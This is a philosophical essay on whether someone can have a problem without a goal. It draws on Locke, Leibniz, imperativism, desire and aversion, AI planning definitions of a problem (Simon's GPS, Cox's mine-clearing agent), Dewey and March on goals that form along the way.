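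Quine's paper also bears on whether we can reword what someone wants. In his example, Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and suspects that he is a spy. Ralph would sincerely deny that Ortcutt, a respected man he once saw at the beach, is a spy. He doesn't know that they are the same man. So we can't always swap one description for another when we report what someone believes, and Quine says that wishing and striving are similar. Even if every way of not being broke is a way of having money, a person may therefore want the first without wanting the second under that description. The swap is safer where the two descriptions are logically equivalent, as with having pie and not lacking pie, although Quine thought it unclear what makes two propositions the same.

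### Locke's change of mind

A bad state might also move people to act without giving them any picture of something better. The philosopher John Locke came close to this view when he revised book II, chapter 21 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In the first edition, of 1690, he held that the greater good, real or apparent, determines the will. His friend William Molyneux objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, that this made all sins proceed from the understanding, and that it seemed harsh to damn people for understanding no better than they do. From the second edition on, Locke held that "some uneasiness" determines the will, meaning any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind.

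Locke gives two examples of men who recognise a greater good but are not moved to pursue it. One is a poor man who admits that plenty is better than poverty but does nothing to become richer as long as he is content. The other is a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and money, and admits that they are worth far more than wine and idle chat. But when the usual hour comes round, he misses his companions and his cup, and goes to the tavern.

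Locke also argued that an absent good cannot move the will because it doesn't exist yet, whereas uneasiness is already in the mind. This argument is weak because the thought of the absent good is already in the mind too, and the relief the drunkard goes out for is as absent as good health.

Locke thought that every pain brings a desire to be rid of it that is as strong as the pain, but that an absent good arouses desire only if we are uneasy without it. This difference helps the objector. Yet Locke also thought that people in pain want something positive, writing that for them "ease is that absent good". So the desire to be rid of pain does have an object, though "ease" is hardly more informative than "not this".

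It is also unclear what Locke meant by "determines". Uneasiness might push the will as a cause, or it might supply what the will aims at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had at least a push in mind, since he constantly writes of uneasiness driving and spurring people. A push would explain why the drunkard gets out of his chair, but not why he heads for the tavern. Habit explains that, because he has long known what relieves this kind of uneasiness. The sad person feels the push but has no such habit to direct it. Locke did think people can usually suspend a desire while they examine its object, so an uneasy person need not act on the first thing that comes to mind.

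Gottfried Leibniz replied to Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he finished in 1704 but did not publish because Locke died that year. He agreed that something like uneasiness is always at work in us, but denied that most of it is pain. He compared it to many little springs pushing to unwind, each too small for us to notice. We often enjoy overcoming these small promptings, so Leibniz thought some disquiet is part of happiness, which he saw as continual progress towards greater goods.

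He also explained people like the drunkard differently. He thought that when people ignore a greater good, it is often because they are thinking about it only in words, without any vivid sense of what the words stand for. If they perceived the good vividly, it would move them. This accounts for the drunkard's failed resolutions about as well as Locke's theory does. But it doesn't show that every small prompting is directed at some good. An unnoticed prompting could serve a purpose without the person aiming at anything, as Wiegman said of the evolved functions of anger.

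### Pain as an order, and craving as the whole problem

Some recent philosophers think that some bad states themselves include a demand for change. Imperativists hold that a pain is more like an order, roughly "make this stop", than like a report that something is wrong. In a 2008 paper, Richard Hall applied the idea to bodily sensations generally, including itches, whose content is something like "scratch!" Colin Klein, who defended imperativism at length in *What the Body Commands* (2015), thinks the order is usually about the body, not the pain. On his view, the pain of a sprained ankle is something like an order to keep weight off the ankle.

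These two orders would guide behaviour very differently. "Keep weight off the ankle" helps you choose what to do by ruling out standing on it, while "Make this stop" specifies only the state to end. If sadness contains an order at all, it seems to be the second kind, since sadness often has no location in the body and no obvious remedy.

A serious objection to imperativism is that orders do not by themselves make anyone care. If a stranger shouts at me to take the weight off my foot, I can understand the order and be unmoved, whereas pain normally bothers people. Klein replies that being in pain is different from minding it. He thinks pain normally moves us because we treat our bodies as having authority over us. He uses this to explain pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with brain damage say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. On his account, these people still receive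 the order but no longer care about their bodies in the way that would lead them to follow it.

This answer is reasonable, but it makes imperativism less helpful to someone who thinks a bad state can motivate people by itself. If pain motivates only those who already care about protecting their bodies, part of the demand for change comes from something they already wanted.

Lukas Gloor's essay *Tranquilism* (2017) uses craving to explain what makes experiences bad. The theory isn't meant to explain action. On this view, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving for it to change. An itch or a worry is bad because it comes with a need for the experience to change, and pleasure is valuable because it drives out such cravings. Locke, too, thought that a little pain was enough to spoil all our pleasure, but he still counted pleasure as a good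 in itself.

An obvious objection to tranquilism is that it makes a joyful afternoon no better for someone than a dull one with which they are perfectly content. Gloor replies that the contented person isn't missing anything from their own point of view. Other people want the joy when they compare the two afternoons, but the contented person doesn't. This may explain why tranquilism seems wrong to people imagining the joyful afternoon. It is less convincing about someone who has had both afternoons and calmly judges, without any craving, that the joyful one was better. Gloor allows that people can have goals on reflection that are not cravings, so he can account for that judgement, but then a person can care about more than tranquilism measures.

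### Is aversion a separate attitude?

If craving for change is bad and wanting something good is not, these may be two different attitudes. René Descartes denied that they are different in *Passions of the soul*. He argued that in pursuing riches we necessarily avoid poverty, and in avoiding illness we pursue health, so pursuit and avoidance involve a single passion. The only difference he saw was in the accompanying emotions. Love, hope and joy accompany the desire when we are led towards a good, and hatred, anxiety and sadness when we are led away from an evil.

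His first example does not quite work, because a person can be neither rich nor poor. Someone who wants only to escape poverty can therefore stop before becoming rich. Likewise, a person can be neither sad nor happy. We need exact opposites to test whether desire and aversion are one attitude or two, and Wayne Sumner supplied an example. If you want it not to rain this afternoon, you could also be said to have an aversion to rain, or a desire for a dry afternoon. A dry afternoon gives you what you want under all three descriptions, so Sumner saw nothing to gain from treating aversion separately.

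Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, replies that two people can want the same weather in different ways, since one may dread clouds while the other is delighted at the prospect of clear skies. His main argument is about well-being. He is strongly averse to being covered in ants, but takes no special delight in being free of them. He would love to be on television, but isn't upset that he probably never will be. He then compares each desire with not caring either way, using numbers that he says not to take too seriously:

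| Desire | He gets what he wants | He doesn't get it | He doesn't care either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 | 0 |

If someone spills a bucket of ants on him, he is much worse off than he would be if he didn't mind ants. But on an ordinary day without ants, he is hardly better off for dreading them. If desire were a single attitude whose strength determined both the benefit of getting something and the harm of not getting it, the stronger of these two desires would bring both the larger benefit and the larger harm, but neither desire does. Pallies concludes that desires usually mix attraction, which accounts for the benefit, with aversion, which accounts for the harm.

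Shelly Kagan worried that if attraction and aversion are separate attitudes, a person could be both attracted to and averse to the same feature of something, which would then be both good and bad for them. Pallies doesn't find this troubling. He imagines a long car ride with an old school friend he no longer has much to say to, and thinks the ride could well be both good and bad for him.

Massin could accept most of what Pallies says about the ants. Pallies introduces attraction with examples such as looking forward to a film, and aversion with ones such as dreading a trip to the dump. These are very like the emotions that, according to Massin, don't convert, in the sense that disliking ants does not amount to liking their absence. The two may disagree only about whether the dread is part of wanting not to have ants on you or merely accompanies it. Descartes had already said that the accompanying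 emotions differ.

Ayars looks for what distinguishes attraction from aversion. The pie example showed that what a person wants doesn't distinguish them. What the person is disposed to do doesn't either, since a disposition to get pie is also a disposition to avoid lacking it. Feelings are a better guide, since we are typically delighted to get a good meal and relieved to catch a flight. But Ayars thinks that delight and relief are effects of the two attitudes, and that something about the attitudes should explain these feelings. The difference can't be that attraction involves expecting pleasure, because someone may be attracted to an ice bath that they expect to be wholly unpleasant.

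Ayars proposes that being attracted to something means seeing it as good, and being averse to its absence means seeing the absence as bad. These differ only if there is a neutral point between good and bad. She argues that there is, since it would be good to win a million dollars tomorrow, but failing to win it would not be bad. Philosophers who think that things are only better or worse than one another, with no neutral point, would have to reject her proposal.

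Neuroscience might provide another kind of evidence. Fanciullo, in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, cites Schroeder's review of the field for the claim that desire and aversion seem to depend on different parts of the brain. That would be hard to explain if an aversion were just a desire that something not be the case. But it would not rule out Descartes's view, because the separate parts might produce the accompanying emotions. Fanciullo also points out that these emotions depend on what people believe. Travellers feel relieved to reach the airport on time even if, unknown to them, the plane has already left, so their relief is a sign of what they wanted but not of whether they got it.

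Ayars's proposal helps explain why an ungoal can seem less than a goal. She describes a professor who teaches only to avoid getting fired, marks essays only to avoid her students' anger, and does research only because she fears insignificance. Even if the professor avoids all these things, she may wonder what she will be "left with". She does have goals, and probably goals in the narrow sense, because she knows what to do to keep her job and can tell whether she still has it. But she lacks anything she sees as good.

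Ayars accepts that this difference may not matter for explaining what people do. At a party, one guest crosses the room because she is drawn to a stranger, and another crosses it because she is afraid of seeming antisocial. Both would rather talk to the stranger than not and know they have to cross the room to do so, which is enough to explain why they cross it.

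## Can a problem be stated without saying what would solve it?

The two guests at the party both know they want to end up on the other side of the room. People who write problem-solving programs have usually assumed that every problem has a known end point like this, and have built that assumption into their definition of a problem.

### Three blocks on a table

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program works out a sequence of actions in advance. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, sets out the field's standard definition of a problem before attacking it. A problem is a triple:

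P = (Σ, s₀, g)

Here s₀ is the initial state, g is a goal expression, and Σ is a transition model, which describes how actions change the world. Σ consists of the set of possible states, the set of available actions, and a function γ that gives the next state for any state and action. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in which g is true.

Suppose that the initial state s₀ is that toy blocks A, B and C are all on a table, and the goal g is that A is on B. If we ignore the moments when a block is in the air and where on the table the blocks stand, there are 13 possible states: one with all the blocks on the table, six with a stack of two, and six with a tower of three. The actions are picking up a block and putting it down somewhere. Under γ, picking up A and putting it on B leads to a state in which A is on B and C is still on the table, so those two actions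 are a solution.

The goal expression can describe more than one state. A is on B in three of the 13 arrangements, and the program can stop at any of them. The definition therefore allows very broad goals. An ungoal such as "The blocks are not all on the table" can serve as g. It is true in 12 of the 13 arrangements, and a program can make it true by putting any block on any other.

The definition requires g to be specified. Without g, a program has a starting point and a list of moves, but it can't check whether any sequence of moves is a solution, so by this definition it doesn't have a problem yet.

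A problem in the classical sense needs a transition model, γ, as well as a goal, g. The sad person could fill in g with "not sad", but they could not fill in γ, because they don't know what a run or a phone call would do. So even if we agree that they have a goal, they don't have a classical problem.

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was an early program of this kind. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what GPS, which he had helped to create, needed before it could start:

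1. a description of the solution state, or a test for whether the program has reached it
2. terms for describing the initial state, the goal state and the states in between
3. operators that change one state into another, with the conditions under which each applies
4. a set of possible differences between states, and tests for detecting them
5. a table linking each difference to the operators that help remove it

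Given the blocks, GPS would compare the initial state with the goal and find that A is not on B. Its table would link this difference to stacking. But GPS can stack A only if it is holding A, so it would detect that second difference and look up an operator for picking A up. Once A was on B, the test would succeed and the program would stop.

The goal given to GPS is therefore a goal in the narrow sense, but much of its guidance comes from its table of remedies. GPS could also work on "not all on the table" if someone had entered stacking as a remedy for that condition.

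### The architect's house

Simon wanted to know whether programs like GPS could handle problems that nobody had prepared for them so thoroughly. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of these conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the initial state, the goal state and every other state it may reach or consider.
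3. It can represent the moves it is able to make, as well as others it may want to think about.
4. It can represent anything it may learn about the problem.
5. If it has to act on the outside world, its model predicts the effects of its actions with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and searching.

A problem is ill-structured if it falls short of these conditions, and Simon thought that even the standard examples of well-structured problems fall short of them. A mechanical checker can test a proof in formal logic, but people often find proofs by analogy with other proofs, or by switching to a representation that nobody had specified beforehand. A chess position has a best move in principle, but players can't compute it. A chess program instead maximises an approximate score, and has to recalculate whenever its opponent makes an unexpected move.

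Designing a house is much less structured than either. Unless the architect uses a standard design, there is at first no definite test of whether a design is good. Nobody could list all the structures and materials that the architect might consider, which include geodesic domes, camel hides and ice. The architect also can't fully predict from drawings and models how the building will behave. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Wright presumably didn't intend.

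Yet architects do design houses, and Simon describes how. The client provides a budget and some idea of how many rooms the family needs. Thinking of a house reminds the architect of other things to settle, such as the style and the type of frame. The architect then divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrics. On reaching the heating, the architect remembers or looks up that it should keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. This gives a definite test for a heating system, so choosing one is a fairly well-structured problem. Simon says the small problems within the design are well structured, although the design as a whole is ill structured.

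Simon therefore thought no new kind of problem solving was needed. A program like GPS could work on the small problem at hand. A second process would recognise familiar features of the situation, retrieve requirements and alternatives from memory, and use them to revise the problem. A robot could use information from its sensors in the same way. He thought a problem looks ill structured when the solver can use only a little information at a time but has access to a vast amount that may become relevant. He found a similar process in Sir Oswyn Murray's description of how the navy designed a battleship. The admirals stated in general terms what speed, armour and guns they wanted, and then one department after another added its own requirements.

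Simon said it was hardly an exaggeration that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised. One objection is that formalising is the real problem solving, and a program like GPS only does what is left. He and Allen Newell had already replied that if this were true, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem, because they could reuse the preparation for the rest. This is a good reply to the extreme version of the objection, but Simon accepted the milder version, that much of the effort goes into giving problems a structure.

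His method has a drawback, which he also acknowledged. The architect may satisfy a requirement early on, forget it, and then break it with a later change. Other requirements may never come to mind. And an architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the floor plan. What counts as a finished house therefore depends partly on how the architect designs it.

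In *Motivating the Notion of Generic Design*, Goel and Pirolli (1989) used Walter Reitman's scheme, in which a problem consists of a starting state, a final state and a way of getting from one to the other. Design problems leave all three underspecified. "Design a vehicle that flies" leaves open whether to use putty or cardboard, and "write a short story" leaves open how the story should end. From 12 records of work in architecture, mechanical engineering and instructional design, they concluded that designers judge a design and decide when to stop by their own standards or those of their institutions. They also complained that theorists in Newell and Simon's tradition had "simply assumed" the solver's goal or motivation.

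Simon's architect starts with a vague goal. Like the person looking for a sloop, the architect knows what kind of thing would do. Simon doesn't discuss anyone who starts with only a complaint, but his method could probably work for them too. Sadness can remind someone of a run that once helped, just as the word "house" can remind an architect of roofs. The method needs a cue that triggers useful memories, but the cue doesn't have to describe the desired outcome.

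### Wicked problems

In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that public policy poses a different kind of problem. Their paper "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" called these problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as a chess problem or an equation.

One mark of a wicked problem is that it has no definitive formulation. Suppose a city wants to reduce poverty. It might define poverty as a lack of income, and trace that to a weak local economy or to workers' lack of skills. Each explanation suggests a remedy, such as attracting employers or training people. Rittel and Webber concluded that planners can't first understand the problem and then look for a solution, because what they need to find out depends on which solutions they have in mind.

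Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or decide that the result is good enough. They can't experiment freely either, because by the time a motorway turns out to be a mistake, it has already changed many people's lives.

Rittel and Webber agree with the classical definition that a full statement of a problem includes what would solve it, but they think this statement results from the work and can't be its starting point. Simon's architect also works out the requirements along the way, so Simon's view is closer to theirs than it first appears. Simon was asking what processes a solver needs, while Rittel and Webber were mostly asking whether there is any correct answer for those processes to find when the people affected disagree about what would count as an improvement. Both views could be right. A planner can use Simon's method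 to produce a housing policy, just as an architect can use it to produce a house, but the tenants and the landlords may still judge the policy by different tests.

### Trouble before the problem

The philosopher John Dewey distinguished having trouble from having a problem. In *The Supremacy Of Method*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he wrote that people in a troubling situation naturally want to act at once. If they first investigate what the trouble is, "the dubious or problematic situation becomes a problem". Experts can sometimes start from a ready-made problem in their own field, but even they have to grope through a new kind of case before they know what the problem is.

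Dewey used "problem" for something people formulate. So far in this report, the word has meant a displeasing state of affairs, which exists before anyone formulates it. Dewey would call that state a problematic or indeterminate situation.

Dewey's *Logic* (1938) defines inquiry as the controlled transformation of an indeterminate situation into a determinate, unified one. Brown's *The Concept of “Situation” in John Dewey’s Logic and Philosophy of Science* describes an indeterminate situation as one in which a disturbance has disordered or halted an activity. The indeterminacy is in the situation and not just in the person's mind, so it doesn't go away just because the person feels better. Dewey complained that people confuse feeling certain with having settled the situation, and will use almost any means to end the discomfort of doubt. This is the danger of a broad negative want, as with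 the debtor who could get rid of a library fine by burning the book.

On Dewey's view, the objector was right that people can be in trouble before they have any idea what would end it, but once they state the problem, they have started to say what would solve it. The University of Houston course notes on the *Logic* say that the statement of a problem must refer to a possible solution, and they mention Dewey's example of a fire in a crowded hall. "There is a fire" describes the trouble, while "How can everyone get out?" states a problem and leads people to look for the exits. If they had asked how to put the fire out, they would have looked for water.

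Even the trouble may presuppose some purpose, however. If an indeterminate situation is a disrupted activity, the person was already doing something. Dewey's fellow pragmatist George Herbert Mead says this outright in *The Philosophy of the Act*, where a problem always stops something one is doing, and its solution is a way to carry on. Brown also describes the determinate situation as the "goal-state" of inquiry. But "a settled situation" adds little to "not this" as a description of what someone in trouble needs, and the people in the hall couldn't use it to decide whether to look for exits or for water.

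### What is wrong with having no roof

Cox, who works on artificial agents, thinks the classical definition describes puzzles and misses what makes something a problem. He has three complaints:

1. It leaves out what is wrong with the initial state.
2. It gives no reason why reaching the goal would solve anything.
3. It leaves people to supply the problem, since the program can't find one for itself.

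The program that puts A on B has no reason to prefer this to leaving A on the table. If something knocks A off, the program makes a new plan, but only because someone gave it the goal of having A on B. Now suppose the blocks are parts of a house. A fourth block, D, is shaped like a roof, and putting it on A will keep out the rain. Written as a triple, this problem has the same form as the first. The triple leaves out the fact that rain in a living space is bad for the person who lives there. We could add that the goal state has a higher utility, a number that represents how much the agent prefers it, but Cox replies that the program still wouldn't know why that state is preferred.

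Cox proposes that a problem is a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. There must be a significant risk that the agent will become less able to achieve its present or future goals, or to choose and carry out particular actions. If neighbours abandon their cars and stop cutting their lawns, a house loses value. Cox counts this as a problem for the owner even if they have no wish to sell, because they might want to later. Older factory workers have a problem when new machines arrive that they don't know how to use, because there is less they can do.

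On this view, the lack of a roof isn't always a problem. It poses no threat while the house is under construction, the weather is dry and the owner's belongings are somewhere else. Once the belongings are inside, the next rain will ruin them. Cox says this loss of value means less benefit and so less choice. This chain of causes explains what is wrong and also suggests the goal of putting on a roof.

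Cox first writes a problem as a list of six items that includes the explanation and the new goal. He then takes those two out, because he wants the agent to work them out for itself. The reduced form is:

P = (s_c, s_e, B_k, H_c)

Here s_c is the state the agent observes and s_e is the state it expected. B_k is its background knowledge, which includes the transition model and its methods for forming goals and plans. H_c is the history of its goals, plans and actions so far. A solution is no longer just a plan. It is a triple:

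(χ, g′, π)

The agent has to return an explanation χ of what is wrong, a new goal g′ that would fix it, and a plan π for reaching that goal. For the house, χ would be that the roof is missing, so rain gets in and ruins the belongings; g′ would be to have a roof; and π would be the steps for building it.

This form defines a problem without including the goal that would solve it, which is what the objector in the comments on Alicorn's post needed. Gause and Weinberg's definition compared what someone perceives with what they desire, whereas Cox compares what the agent perceives with what it expected. But a surprise can be welcome or unimportant, so the agent also needs a way to tell which surprises are problems.

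### The underwater vehicle

Cox's demonstration shows where that further standard comes from. His program, MIDCA, controlled a simulated underwater vehicle that was clearing mines from a harbour so that ships could pass along a fixed lane. Its three initial goals were to clear one area within the lane, clear a second, and have the vehicle stored at the end. It produced a seven-step plan.

On the way to the first area, the vehicle's sonar detected a mine where the program expected none. Using a stored pattern of explanation, the program concluded that an enemy vessel might have laid it. The mine was outside the shipping lane, so the program did not class it as a problem for shipping. It adopted the new goal of avoiding the mine and changed its plan. Between the two areas, the vehicle came across another unexpected mine. The program explained it in the same way but classed it as a problem because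 it was inside the lane. The program adopted the goal of clearing the mine and made another plan, after which ships could use the lane.

This is an illustration, not a test against other methods. Cox doesn't claim to have solved problem recognition, and he reports that agents find it hard to tell real problems from minor discrepancies.

The first mine also fits his definition awkwardly. It could have destroyed the vehicle and so prevented the program from reaching any of its three goals. That is a significant risk of losing the ability to achieve current goals, so by his definition the mine was a problem for the agent. Yet the program classified it as harmless, because the people who set up the simulation had chosen to classify mines by whether they endangered shipping.

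### Goals by the side door

Cox may have only moved goals into his definition of a problem rather than got rid of them, since he says a problem threatens the agent's ability to achieve "its current or future goals". An agent that could never have any goals could have a problem only under the other half of the definition, by losing the ability to do particular things. But people often lose such abilities without minding. If a shop I would never visit closes, I can no longer shop there, but this is hardly a problem for me. Cox requires the risk to be significant, and it is hard to see how to judge significance without asking what the agent wants or may come to want.

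The same thing happens in his formal system. He writes goal formulation as β(s, ∅) → g, where the function β takes a state s and no existing goal, and returns a new goal g. β could return "clear this mine" only because the program had a rule for which mines matter, so the goal did not come from facts alone, although the empty symbol makes it look that way.

Still, the goals that come back are different from the one he removed. The house owner's possible wish to sell makes the neglected lawns a problem, but it doesn't determine what to do about them. The owner might talk to the neighbours, complain to the council or move soon. Cox therefore gives good support to the claim that someone can have a problem without yet having a goal that would solve it, which is all the objector needed. He doesn't support the stronger claim that someone can have a problem without wanting anything at all.

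A critic could reply that Cox's new goals are merely steps towards a larger goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose the vehicle's original goal had been "the whole lane is safe and the vehicle comes home". Then avoiding the first mine and clearing the second would have been ordinary subgoals, and a planner that could update its plan would have found them. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* (Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, 2022) reports that Paredes and Ruml argued more generally in 2017 that goal reasoning, in which agents form and change their own goals, is just planning at several levels of abstraction. This seems right for the mine example but is less convincing for the house owner, unless we credit them with a goal as vague as "keep my options open".

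Cardona-Rivera and colleagues think goal reasoning is still worth defining separately. They call a problem closed if its goals are fixed in advance and open if the agent may have to change them. They suggest that goal-reasoning programs all work to restore broken invariants, conditions that the agent must maintain. The agent needs to reconsider its goals only when an invariant breaks. It then checks whether it needs a new goal and, if so, finds one by applying stored templates. In their example, a character in an adventure game asks for an item, and a template gives the player's program the goal that the character have it.

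Whether an invariant is a goal depends on the definition. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) counts it as one, distinguishing "transient goals", such as a self-driving car's destination, from "invariant goals", which are constraints the car must respect throughout the journey. Both are goals in the broad sense, but an invariant on its own is not much of a goal in the narrow sense, because it doesn't specify what the agent should do when the invariant is violated. In Cardona-Rivera and colleagues' proposal, the templates help by supplying a more specific goal, and a planner then finds the actions to achieve it.

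Other recent work also derives new goals from something the agent already has. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a design for software agents that run networks. One component turns a need into a "meta-goal", a set of goals, and another chooses a new goal from the set. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists forming goals among the abilities AI systems still lack, on the grounds that prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions mostly drive what they do. If Cox's program is a guide, giving an agent more rules for forming goals would change which goals it forms, but the rules would still depend on some standard of what counts as trouble.

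Cox's definition has more difficulty with bad states that don't get in the way of anything. Suppose someone who had planned only to lie on the sofa all afternoon has a headache that will be gone by morning. The headache limits their choices very little, yet it is plainly a problem for them, and they know what is wrong with it without tracing its effects on their other goals. Sadness can be like this too. Cox could say that the headache conflicts with a standing goal of being free from pain, but this is only a negative want, which the objector refused to call a goal.

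## Is an unstated goal already there, or is it made along the way?

The commenter who answered the objector appealed instead to a goal that a person has but can't state yet. Whether the person does have such a goal depends on why they can't state it.

Someone who craves a soup their grandmother used to make, but doesn't know its name or ingredients, has a definite goal and lacks the words for it. Someone else may want an interesting holiday. Some trips would clearly count and a week in an airport hotel clearly wouldn't, but for many others there is no answer yet. A school leaver who takes the first job going, with no idea what sort of work they would like, may have no goal for their working life. All three might say "I don't know what I want", but the commenter's claim fits the person craving soup much better than it fits the school leaver.

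### Wants that are narrower than the words for them

In "Specifying Desires" (2013), the philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that a report of what someone wants can be true even though it leaves out part of what would satisfy them. Suppose it's true that Fiona wants to catch a fish, but only an edible one big enough for a meal would satisfy her. If she catches a poisoned minnow, she has caught a fish but doesn't have what she wanted.

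Fiona would get what she wants in only some of the possible outcomes in which she catches a fish, but the report of her want covers all of them. Fara saw this as a problem for extending the standard theories of belief reports to wants, because on those theories a report is true only if it gives the content of the belief exactly.

Fiona's behaviour suggests that she didn't want just any fish. People tend to do what they think will satisfy their wants, and she wouldn't cross the boat to net a poisoned minnow. But she may want any fish, even the minnow, and have other wants that outweigh this one. In that case, she did get what she wanted when she caught a fish, and is disappointed only because she also wanted dinner. On either view, she required the fish to be edible before she caught anything, even though she hadn't said so.

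This weakens the complaint that an ungoal is too broad, because what the sad person wants may be narrower than the words "not sad".

Fiona's case is easy, though, because she can already say most of what she wants, and she would rule out poisoned minnows at once if asked. It's much less plausible that the sad person has unspoken requirements that add up to "a visit from my cousin".

### Knowing it when you see it

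One way to look for an unstated goal is to suggest things to the person. If they keep saying no and then say "yes, that's it", they seem to have known what they wanted all along. Remembering a forgotten name is like this. William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the gap a forgotten name leaves is "intensely active", because wrong names feel wrong as soon as they come to mind. The correct name is already settled before anyone finds it, and other people can check it.

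Wants are harder to check. Suppose someone turns down twenty flats and buys the twenty-first. The refusals are good evidence that the buyer had standards, but the purchase is much weaker evidence that they had wanted a flat like this one all along, since several quite different flats might have met the same standards. The viewings may also have changed the standards. If the third flat had a garden, the buyer may then have rejected flats without one, even though they had never thought about gardens before.

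If the goal was fully settled before the search began, the order of the viewings shouldn't affect which flat a buyer chooses. You could test this by showing the same flats to similar buyers in different orders. If their choices varied with the order, the viewings helped form the goal.

A buyer's sense of having recognised the right flat is weak evidence that the goal was already there. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the switches, and some gave a reason that was true only of the wrong face, such as that they liked her earrings. Very little was at stake, and a buyer would presumably notice being given the wrong flat. But people can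 evidently be sincere when they say they wanted something they rejected a moment earlier.

Something does not become the goal just because it ends the search. Bertrand Russell came close to saying that it does in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), where he treated the purpose of restless behaviour as whatever brings it to rest. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted to eat an apple, and someone punched him in the stomach and took away his appetite, Russell would have to say that he had wanted the punch.

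### Deciding what would count

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. If this is right, people must have their ends before they start thinking about what to do, which would support the commenter's view.

Aurel Kolnai argued the opposite in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). A means to one end usually affects other things the person cares about, so choosing the means involves deciding how much each of these things matters. A doctor choosing between a treatment that prolongs life and one that relieves pain is partly deciding what would count as healing this patient.

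Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reads Aristotle more generously. "What contributes to an end" can include whatever would make up the end, as well as the means of bringing it about. One of his examples is an interesting holiday. The difficulty is deciding what would count as one, and you can't start booking trains until you have settled on something like walking in the Alps. Wiggins uses this to explain why Aristotle thought choices reveal character. Self-indulgent people also want to live well, but their choices show that they are mistaken about what living well is.

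Henry Richardson's *Rational Deliberation of Ends* argues that people can fill in an end like this rationally, by judging how well a more specific version of it fits with their other commitments. Walking in the Alps might fit with wanting more exercise and with having a partner who hates beaches. If it clashes with the budget, either the holiday or the budget can change. *Ends in deliberation*, a chapter of Richardson's 1994 book on the subject, uses "end" for something that is central to deliberating about what to do, even if it only frames a problem. In that undemanding sense, "not sad" could be an end.

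The holidaymaker discovered that some trips wouldn't do and decided which of the others to want. A defender of the commenter can rightly say that the person wanted an interesting holiday from the start, and that everything afterwards was working out the details. That vague goal ruled out the airport hotel, but it didn't favour the Alps over a week of museums in Naples, which might have fitted the person's other commitments just as well. If we say that the Alps were the hidden goal all along, we have no reason not to say the same of Naples.

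### Goals that arrive in the middle

John Dewey thought that even a vague goal can form after an activity has begun. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he wrote that "men do not shoot because targets exist". He imagined that people first throw and shoot as an instinctive reaction to something, notice what happens, and then throw with a result in mind. Eventually they put up targets to make the activity more effective and meaningful.

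Dewey called the result that people have in mind an end-in-view. They foresee it while they are acting, use it to direct what they do next, and can change it as they find out what it involves. *Theory of Valuation* (1939) uses a comic story by Charles Lamb about people who first tasted roast pork when a house burned down with pigs inside, and who from then on burned down a house whenever they wanted pork. If the end is fixed and only the means are open to question, roast pork is a good end and burning houses reliably achieves it. Sensible people notice that they are losing their houses and revise their end, for instance to having roast pork without destroying a home.

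It seems right to say that the villagers never wanted pork if it meant losing a house, just as Fiona never wanted a poisoned minnow. It is less convincing to say that the first throwers wanted to hit a bullseye all along, because nobody can have wanted that before there were any. Dewey doesn't provide a clear case of purposeful action without a goal, since he describes the first throws as instinctive and says people act intelligently once they have an end in view. But he does explain how acting can produce a goal that the person didn't have when they started.

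The organisation theorist James March made a similar point about companies, universities and individuals in his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness". A short handout on the essay, with the same title, lists three ideas that March considered articles of faith in modern society. One is "the preexistence of purpose", the idea that we begin with goals, base our choices on them, and can adequately explain our actions only by citing them. This is almost the same as the commenter's claim. March suggested that people should sometimes treat their goals as hypotheses, and act partly to find out whether those goals are worth having.

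In a later, more formal paper, *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) divides rational choice into a guess about uncertain future consequences and a guess about uncertain future preferences. If you buy a piano, you are guessing whether you will keep practising and whether you will still care about playing in five years. The second guess is odd because owning the piano may help to make you care about playing.

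In *Playfulness, ideology and the technology of foolishness*, Casalini, Fioretti and Pyka (2016) explain March's idea through his comparison with children. A baby may have the goal of reaching an object, and a few years later the same child may have the goal of learning arithmetic. Adults see this as progress towards better goals and try to encourage it with toys. March wondered why adults shouldn't do the same for themselves. The comparison is a problem for the view that goals always exist in advance. The baby plainly acts on purpose, but it would be strange to say that it already wants to learn arithmetic and can't put this into words.

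Casalini and colleagues also studied a small German engineering firm called iPLON. Victor Thamburaj founded it in 1997 to install distributed control, a technology in which microchips in separate devices communicate without going through a central computer. In 2007 the firm began using the technology to control solar panels, which soon became its main business. The researchers believe the staff's deep commitment to distributed control enabled them to turn chance encounters into business.

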